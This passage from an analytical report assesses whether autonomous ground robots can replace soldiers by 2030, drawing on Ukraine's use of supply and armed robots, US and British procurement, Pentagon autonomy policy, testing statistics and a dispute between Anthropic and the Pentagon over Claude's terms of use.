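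The main thing Ukraine adds to the forecast for 2030 is that a supply robot can become militarily useful without better software if the enemy buys more drones. Morton excluded remotely controlled machines from his definition, and the National Research Council expected them to need too many people. Ukrainian units wanted them anyway, because they were cheap and enemy drones had made supply trips so dangerous for people.

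The same arithmetic applies to a carrier that drives itself. At RACER's second target of one intervention every 10 km, it would finish 37% of 10 km trips unaided. If every failure meant a lost vehicle, the loss rate would be 63% even without enemy action, which is still under the 71% limit on the route with a 1-in-100 risk. But if better sensors and computers tripled the price to $60,000, the same $400,000 would buy fewer than seven carriers, and the limit would fall to about 45%, below the loss rate.

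### Robots in combat

Armed robots have done well when defending a fixed position. In 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade used one with a heavy machine gun to hold a stretch of the front for 45 days. Aerial drones watched for Russian soldiers, and operators about 4 km back aimed and fired the gun over a radio link. The robot replaced infantry at that position, though someone had to service it periodically. It doesn't meet the standard for the combat task because operators controlled it remotely.

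Attacks have had mixed results. Ukrainian forces used dozens of ground robots and aerial drones near Lyptsi in December 2024, and in February 2026 they cleared a strongpoint near Kupiansk without sending in any soldiers, according to the think tank CEPA. In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots, some with grenade launchers and anti-tank weapons, at Russian positions near Lyman, according to *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* (Defense Express). The Russian drones won, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). Axe thinks another 28 might get through, since Ukraine is building tens of thousands of robots.

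Ukraine has found less use for ground robots in scouting than in any other task, even though Farrell includes reconnaissance among their jobs. This is probably because aerial drones scout so well. Ukraine is making more than 7 million of them this year, and they can look into a wood without crossing obstacles such as ditches to reach it. A ground scout would be useful mainly where drones can't fly or can't see, such as in bad weather or under thick trees. The war has therefore created a huge demand for supply robots but rather little for ground scouts, and it may not have sped up the development of ground scouts much.

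### Whether jamming will force autonomy

People who expect the war to push robots towards autonomy can point to Russia's jamming. Bidochko reports that since mid-2026 Russia has used dedicated systems to flood the frequencies that Starlink terminals use. These systems target drones flying far behind the front, but they also affect ground robots on the same connection. Dependence on one company is also a risk. In October 2026 Defense One covered a Starlink outage in Ukraine. Logged missions still reached a record that month but hardly rose in November, and the totals alone can't show whether the outage was a factor.

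CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of aerial drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, because they no longer needed a constant communications link or such a skilled pilot. The same software would do much less for a ground robot, because a drone flying its last stretch to a target has no mud or craters to cross.

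The other pressure is the need for operators. Each additional machine generally needs another operator, and the Lowy Institute notes that a ground mission usually takes a team. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that experienced instructors are scarce and that the best methods go out of date in about six months.

Still, Ukraine doesn't need an enormous number of drivers. If October's 31,398 missions took five hours each, they required about 157,000 hours of driving, or around 1,050 people driving 150 hours a month each. Counting navigators, planners, mechanics and rest days might multiply this several times. Ukraine could probably still find the people if it had enough instructors, but staffing ten times as many missions would be much harder.

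Vladyslav Urubkov of the Come Back Alive Foundation, which equips Ukrainian units, takes the other view. The summary of his interview in the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* (2026) identifies stable connections, reliability and survival as the near-term challenge, and describes full autonomy as not yet a reality. On this view, armies can manage for years with several links per robot, more relay drones and better training. Missions quadrupled in 2026 while Russia was jamming, which supports this view so far. If Rivero is right that drones destroy most robots, better self-driving would also do little to reduce the biggest danger.

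Both views are compatible with a robot that drives itself only when the link drops, and this seems the most likely outcome by 2030. Its software could be far less reliable than if the robot drove itself the whole way. A carrier that only just met RACER's second target would have a 90% chance of crossing a 1 km gap in coverage. Backing out along its own tracks should be easier still, because it has just driven over that ground. Bidochko already lists continuing or returning after a lost link among the development priorities. The ministry has also begun to buy robots to its own technical specifications, so a tender that required this function would be a good sign of change.

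This would weaken the case for full autonomy, at least for supply. Once a robot can drive through short gaps in its connection, longer autonomous driving saves fewer additional vehicles, and the main remaining benefit is that one person can supervise several robots. Full autonomy would matter more if Russia could cut satellite links along the whole front for weeks at a time.

### Ryan's forecast from 2018

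Mick Ryan, then a major general in the Australian Army, wrote in CSBA's *Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces* (2018) that ground forces were nearly certain to employ tens of thousands of robots by the middle of the century. He wanted Western armies to start planning for the years up to 2030. In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026), he writes that things have changed "even faster than I anticipated".

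That is clearly right about the numbers. Ukraine received about 17,000 robots in 2024 and 2025 and contracted for over 22,000 more in the first part of 2026. It may not have tens of thousands in working order at once, but it is buying tens of thousands roughly 24 years before Ryan's date. The rule Fye's team used would count the forecast as a failure for being too pessimistic, because it allows a 32-year forecast a margin of less than ten years. Kott and Perconti would score the forecast as a success.

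Ryan and Morton erred in opposite directions, partly because they counted different machines. Morton expected too many robots by 2030 and required them to be at least semi-autonomous. Ryan expected fewer robots, and expected them later, but he didn't specify how they would be controlled, so a robot driven by a human counts. He points out that the vehicles at Lyptsi needed human operators. His forecast came true early because of a big war and cheap parts, so its early fulfillment is weak evidence that autonomy is ahead of schedule.

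### Whether other wars would be similar

Much of what works in Ukraine depends on the front moving slowly. NC-13's operators planned their route on satellite images, and until sunrise they followed the robots' progress on aerial footage that was a day or two old. Workshops are close enough to repair robots in hours. Drivers get to know the ground, but some reuse the same routes for too long. A battalion commander told Euromaidan Press of operators who had used one supply route for half a year, which makes it easier for drones to ambush the robots there.

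In a fast-moving war, the pictures would be out of date and the workshops would have to keep moving. Supply robots travel at up to 15 km/h, too slowly to keep up with an armoured advance. Ryan describes robots as essential to Operation Vivaldi, Ukraine's 2026 offensive around Lyman, but that was still a fairly local fight. A report he links to gives the area recaptured as 125 square kilometres, or roughly 11 km by 11 km.

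Bidochko thinks the reduction in casualties is specific to Ukraine's situation, where soldiers are too few and supply routes are under constant watch. An army fighting overseas would have to bring its spare parts, repair teams and communications with it. The Strategist replies, in effect, that armies expecting to control the air may end up in a similar war of attrition anyway. NATO's small eastern members have the most reason to prepare for that, since they are short of both people and territory.

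A richer army might spend far more than $400,000 to prevent a casualty, which would make robots worth sending even on safer routes. But richer armies also tend to buy more expensive robots, which cancels part of that advantage. The Pentagon has started to follow Ukraine's example, but many of its robots are more complicated than the expendable ones Kyiv buys (Croxton, 2026, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*).

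## Buying decisions in 2025 and 2026

Armies have to place orders without knowing when robots will be able to drive and fight by themselves. In 2025 and 2026 the US Army dropped an expensive robotic fighting vehicle and asked for a cheaper one, the Marine Corps ordered about a dozen self-driving vehicles, and Britain budgeted far more for crewed armour than for ground robots. These decisions differ mainly in how much each force would lose if autonomy came late.

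### The end of the Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Robotic Combat Vehicle was meant to scout ahead of the US Army's crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes plans for three sizes, from an expendable vehicle of up to 10 tons to a 30-ton model with a gun that could defeat any known enemy armour. By 2024 the Army had settled on a single design. It expected to equip the first unit in fiscal year 2028.

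Operators in crewed vehicles would control the robots, so the plan did not depend on autonomy. The Army hoped that better software would eventually let one person control several robots. After it assessed off-road driving software in June 2024, an official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". The Army's own driving software was also behind, and its leaders conceded that soldiers could use the first robots only for limited kinds of missions.

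The Army still picked a winner, Textron's Ripsaw 3, but never signed the contract. On May 1, 2025, Major General Glenn Dean told staff by email that development would stop, according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*. An Army source said the service didn't want to commit to one vendor and "pay almost $3 million per copy". Leaders had also listed the programme as a possible cut while looking for 8% of the budget to move to higher priorities. Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the decision "a real mistake", as Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle* reports.

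The cancellation is weak evidence about autonomy, because the Army had known about the software's problems for almost a year and had continued anyway. But poor software probably made the price harder to defend. A remotely controlled vehicle needs an operator whatever its price, and for $3 million Ukraine could buy about 150 ground robots at $20,000 each.

In August 2025, the Army asked industry for a cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle. Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025) lists the main requirements as a price below $650,000, a payload of at least 1,000 kg and an off-road speed of 40 km/h. Soldiers would steer it by "basic teleoperation", and it would also have software for driving between waypoints, following a leader and keeping watch. The Army added that the choice of autonomy hardware must not make the vehicle worse at its missions. The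 vehicle would still be useful if its autonomy software worked poorly, but each one would then need an operator and a working communications link.

### Small orders for self-driving vehicles

The Marine Corps has taken more of a risk on autonomy, but with very few vehicles. In June 2026 the Pentagon awarded a production contract for fully autonomous ground vehicles to Overland AI, which grew out of one of DARPA's off-road research teams. *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production* (Williams, 2026) values the contract at nearly $20 million. *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (Seck, 2026) reports that the company will deliver "about a dozen" in about nine months, or around March 2027. The vehicles will first carry supplies for a mobile air defence system whose trucks shoot down drones.

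The contract works out at roughly $1.7 million per vehicle, though the price may also cover software, support and integrating the vehicles into the air defence system. Overland AI's chief executive, Byron Boots, says the US military has moved "beyond experimentation and prototyping". This is true of the type of contract, but a dozen vehicles is about as many as a trial would use.

Without autonomy, this purchase would be only partly useful. Marines could presumably drive the vehicles by remote control over short distances, and the air defence trucks would still have their own crews. However, the Marine Corps would have overpaid, because a much cheaper remotely controlled carrier could do the same job. It can afford that risk because the purchase is only $20 million.

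The Army is awarding similar small contracts to several companies. Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles* covers software that lets existing infantry vehicles drive themselves, and Breaking Defense (2024) covers robotic mules that carry equipment for soldiers on foot. John's *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (2026) describes the Army's plan to resupply infantry at the front. Seapower's *Neya Systems Wins $6M Large-Scale Autonomous Fuel Distribution Contract* (2026) describes a Pentagon order for a fleet of uncrewed boats and ground vehicles that deliver fuel. The last column below is a judgement about each project, not an official position.

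| Project | Orders so far | Next step | If autonomy disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving software for existing infantry vehicles | Three contracts worth $15.5 million in total | Soldiers were due to evaluate prototypes from May 2026 | A soldier can take the wheel |
| Robotic mules, second version | Eight prototypes from each of two companies, $22 million in total | Production contract planned for late fiscal 2027, for up to 2,195 vehicles | A soldier walking nearby can steer |
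| Infantry Last Tactical Mile | Six companies chosen in August 2026 | Assessment with an Army unit in early 2027, then a production decision | Useful by remote control while the link holds |
| Fuel distribution | One contract worth $5.9 million | Delivery of a combined system | Much less useful, since every vehicle would need an operator |

These projects are part of the wider turn to ground robots that Croxton reported in November 2026. That turn is still small. The Marine Corps contract and the three priced projects in the table total about $63 million, while the 22,000 robots that Ukraine contracted for in the first part of 2026 would cost about $440 million at $20,000 each. The list isn't complete. *American Rheinmetall to deliver hybrid‑powered UGVs to US Army* (Singsit, 2026) describes another Army contract, and Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options*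 mentions an uncrewed version of the Humvee.

The Pentagon now has an office for uncrewed systems, and defence secretary Pete Hegseth wants a new command for autonomous ones, although Defense One reported in October that funding and force structure could be obstacles. Ground robots don't yet seem to be among the Army's top priorities. At a hearing in June 2026, the Army official Jesse Tolleson listed priorities that the next budget would fully fund. The list included a new crewed fighting vehicle and a new tank but no ground robot (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Army Force Modernization*, 2026).

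The Army ordered prototypes of its second robotic mule in September 2024 and planned to sign a production contract three years later. If a new programme began now and took as long, the Army would sign its production contract at the end of 2029. American units are therefore unlikely to have large numbers of any supply robot by 2030 unless it is already in one of these competitions or the Army buys much faster than usual.

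### Britain's plan for 2030

In a speech published as *International Armoured Vehicle Conference 2026* (British Army, 2026), the head of the British Army described AI-driven technology as the "big, bold bet" for tripling the army's fighting power between 2024 and 2030. Fighting power has no agreed unit, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the army has met this target.

In *The Defence Investment Plan*, the UK government promised more than £5 billion for uncrewed systems over the rest of the parliament, mostly for systems other than ground vehicles. Breaking Defense (2026) reports £150 million to develop uncrewed ground vehicles. That is less than 5% of what Britain plans to spend on two crewed vehicles, with £2.2 billion for new Boxer armoured vehicles and £1.1 billion to finish upgrading Challenger 3 tanks. These sums were uncertain when the plan came out because Britain was about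 to change its prime minister.

The UK government expects to have up to 24 armed autonomous drones flying alongside the army's Apache helicopters by 2030, which is the plan's clearest promise about autonomy for that year. It made a much looser commitment on ground vehicles, announcing a programme to develop and build them quickly through British industry.

A trial on Salisbury Plain gives some idea of what the army wants. According to the UK government, one operator in a crewed vehicle commanded a drone and two ground vehicles, whose software detected and classified threats and reported them to the operator. This is partial autonomy for scouting. It requires fewer people, because one operator handles three machines, but like DARPA's test at Fort Knox, it depends on a working communications link.

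Britain will lose some development money if ground autonomy is late, but it will still have its tanks and Boxers. If autonomy arrives early, it will have few robots that can use it. The army's plans for 2035 are much more exposed to a delay. Resilience Media reports that the army wants a mix of 20% crewed vehicles, 40% platforms it is prepared to lose and 40% cheap one-way weapons. It could build that mix with remote control, but would need many operators. France has allowed more time, with its programme for autonomous army robots aiming for deployment between 2030 and 2035, according to Defence IQ.

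### Predictions for 2030 and who gains from them

Most people who make public predictions about military autonomy have something to gain or lose from the date.

| Who | Prediction or judgement | Interest in an early date |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Levin, Anduril | By 2030 autonomy and AI will be "baseline" | Anduril sells autonomous weapons |
| Brandon Tseng, Shield AI | By 2030 the top 25 militaries will have announced armies of over a million drones | Shield AI sells software that flies drones |
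| Byron Boots, Overland AI | Ground autonomy is already mature | Overland AI sells it |
| Head of the British Army | Triple the army's 2024 fighting power by 2030 | A near date helps to win money and speed up reform |
| US Army official, 2024 | Off-road autonomy needs a lot more development | Little; a buyer may gain from playing down what sellers offer |
| Joshua Wallin, Center for a New American Security | Autonomy has been very difficult on the ground | No obvious gain |
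| Owen Daniels, for the Atlantic Council | Technology is ahead of the rules, testing and training needed to use it | Technology companies helped fund the work |

The first two predictions come from a panel at the Singapore Airshow in February 2026, which *Where's Military AI Headed In 2030?* (Wall, 2026) covered. Neither is much of a forecast about ground robots. Tseng's would come true if 25 governments made announcements, even if they never built the drones. Tseng's reason for expecting autonomy is that a country can field 20 million drones but can't train 20 million pilots. This is an argument about demand, but armies have wanted self-driving supply vehicles for decades without getting them.

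Boots is the only one of the three makers who talked about land, and Overland AI knows more about its vehicles' failures than almost anyone outside the company. A published figure for how far the vehicles drive between interventions would be stronger evidence than a statement that the technology is mature. The heads of Boeing and Northrop Grumman also made encouraging statements before the US missed its 2015 goal.

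Makers can be right even when they have an interest in predicting an early date, and people without that interest can predict too late a date. Mick Ryan, for example, expected it to take longer than it did for an army to buy ground robots in large numbers. One way to use a maker's forecast is to treat it as close to the earliest plausible date. None of the three makers in the table predicted that robots would replace infantry by 2030. This is only mild evidence that robots won't, since two of the makers were speaking at an airshow.

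In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) worries more about what happens after the technology arrives. Daniels thinks US forces should assume they will have poor communications or none in future operations. AI could help, for example by tracking targets after a system loses its operator, but in Daniels's view the military hasn't settled who has authority over such systems or tested them enough for troops to trust them. Four companies, including the defence contractor Leidos, supported the work. They might gain from a recommendation to test and adopt AI faster, though Daniels alone was responsible for the conclusions.

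### Rules that can delay use

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a human to approve every shot, although people often assume it does.

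Weapons that attack only targets a person has chosen don't need this review. Neither do some supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed robots against objects such as incoming missiles and drones, though not against people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed supply carriers or scouts that only send reports, but a robot that clears a trench by itself would need both reviews. A robot can therefore be allowed to do some of a soldier's tasks years before it is allowed to do the rest. The exemption for defensive weapons suggests that the first American ground vehicles to fire on their own will probably shoot at drones.

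The directive is a policy, not a law, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress's approval. The delay the directive causes could shrink quickly in a war, or under leaders who want autonomous weapons sooner.

Testing is harder to speed up. The directive requires developers to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and to retest it after significant changes. How much testing is needed depends on which kind of mistake matters. Suppose the unit assessing the Army's infantry supply robots in early 2027 sends them on 60 trips and every one succeeds. The Army could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of trips would fail under the same conditions, which is reliable enough for a carrier on a dangerous route. To show with the same confidence that a weapon would attack the wrong target in fewer than one in 1,000 decisions, testers would need about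 3,000 decisions without such an error.

Frequent software updates make this worse. If a company releases a major update every three months and a full test takes six months, the fully tested version is always at least two updates old. The Army then has to choose between using old software and trusting partial tests of the new version. At the June 2026 hearing, Lieutenant General Edmond Brown promised independent and thorough testing alongside experiments with new equipment. The Army also wants to deliver that equipment faster, so it will sometimes have to either test less thoroughly or deliver later.

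### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a supplier's terms of use became another possible obstacle. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dispute that followed, based on a court opinion. In January, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26. The following week, Hegseth declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

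Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because it did not believe current frontier models were "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons", according to a statement quoted by Built In. The company wrote that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. Amodei also said that AI can't make judgements as humans do, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also objected to mass surveillance, which it considered a violation of rights however well the software worked.

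The Pentagon's argument was mainly about who should decide how it uses Claude. According to S&P Global, it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency. President Trump made the same argument more forcefully and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

These positions don't conflict on reliability. An official could think Claude wasn't ready to control a weapon and still object to a contract that let a company make that decision. Anthropic's statement was about "today's" models, so its objection about reliability could disappear as models improve. The two sides would still disagree about who should judge when the models were reliable enough.

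The statement is modest evidence about AI in early 2026. A company usually loses business when it says its product isn't good enough for a job, and Anthropic lost a lot. But it may also have wanted to protect its reputation for caution and avoid blame for an accident. More importantly, its judgement was about large frontier models, while a ground robot under jamming would have to rely on smaller software on board. The dispute is therefore some evidence about the combat task but almost none about whether a carrier can drive through a wood.

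The courts have reached different results in two cases under different laws. In late August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on AI (Fortune, 2026). The second case was still pending (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Pentagon official Emil Michael then said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

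In the second case, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 on September 25 to uphold the Pentagon's decision (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The exclusion stands unless that request or a later appeal succeeds.

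The outcome probably matters little for a 2030 forecast. The Pentagon can buy from other AI companies, and specialists such as Overland AI supply the driving software for most of its ground robots.

### Choosing with a rough forecast

A buyer doesn't always need a precise forecast. Suppose an army has three options: build a force that depends on autonomy, buy remotely controlled vehicles that it can upgrade later, or wait. The values below are invented, and higher is better. "Autonomy arrives" means that by 2030 machines can do the job, the army has enough proof to rely on them, and it has permission to use them.

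| Choice | Autonomy arrives by 2030 | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Force that depends on autonomy | 100 | −60 |
| Remotely controlled vehicles that can be upgraded | 70 | 10 |
| Wait | 20 | 20 |

If *p* is the probability that autonomy arrives, the average value of each choice is:

- dependent force: 100*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 160*p* − 60
- upgradeable vehicles: 70*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 60*p* + 10
- waiting: 20

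Upgradeable vehicles beat waiting when 60*p* + 10 is more than 20, which happens when *p* is above about 17%. The dependent force beats upgradeable vehicles only when *p* is above 70%. A buyer who puts the chance at 25% and one who puts it at 65% should therefore both buy upgradeable vehicles, even though they disagree a lot about AI.

A better forecast is worth paying for only if it might change the choice. Here, moving the estimate from 40% to 60% would not change it, but certainty would. At *p* = 50%, upgradeable vehicles are worth 40 on average. An army that knew the answer in advance would choose the dependent force half the time and wait the other half, averaging 60.

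The values matter more than small changes in the probability, as these variations show.

| Change to the example | Upgradeable vehicles are best when *p* is |
|---|---|
| None | 17–70% |
| Upgrading costs 30 | 33–54% |
| Upgrading costs 40 | Never clearly best; all three choices tie at 50% |
| Remote control is worth 30, not 10, if autonomy doesn't arrive | Anything up to 75% |
| A rival gets autonomy first: waiting falls to −40 and upgradeable vehicles to 50 if autonomy arrives | 10–58% |

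Upgrading could easily be expensive. A vehicle built for remote control may lack the power, cooling or sensor mounts that autonomous driving needs, and its maker may control the software that the Army wants to replace. The Army has started to work on the software problem. At the June hearing, Brown described an event at Fort Carson where engineers gained access to the software interfaces of 78 of 80 vendors. That event was about air and drone defence, so it is still unclear how easily the Army could replace the software in a ground robot.

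Buying cheap robots avoids this problem. An army that loses most of its robots within a few months can put new software in the next batch instead of upgrading the old one. A $650,000 vehicle has to last for years, so its buyer has to guess now what hardware the software of 2030 will need.

For an army already in Ukraine's position, remotely controlled robots are worth having even if autonomy never comes, so buying them is better than waiting, however likely autonomy is (the fourth row of the table). This is probably the biggest difference between Ukraine's decision and Britain's. Even if both had the same forecast for autonomy, it would make sense for Ukraine to buy tens of thousands of robots while Britain spent £150 million on development.

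If a rival adopts autonomy first, waiting becomes more dangerous. The case for depending on autonomy also becomes stronger, because an army that has to upgrade its vehicles will be behind for a while. But in the example, the probability still has to reach 58% before an army should build a force that can't work without autonomy. Fear of a rival may also lead officials to overestimate that probability. If a rival only announces autonomous units or shows them driving on a parade ground, officials should barely change their estimate.
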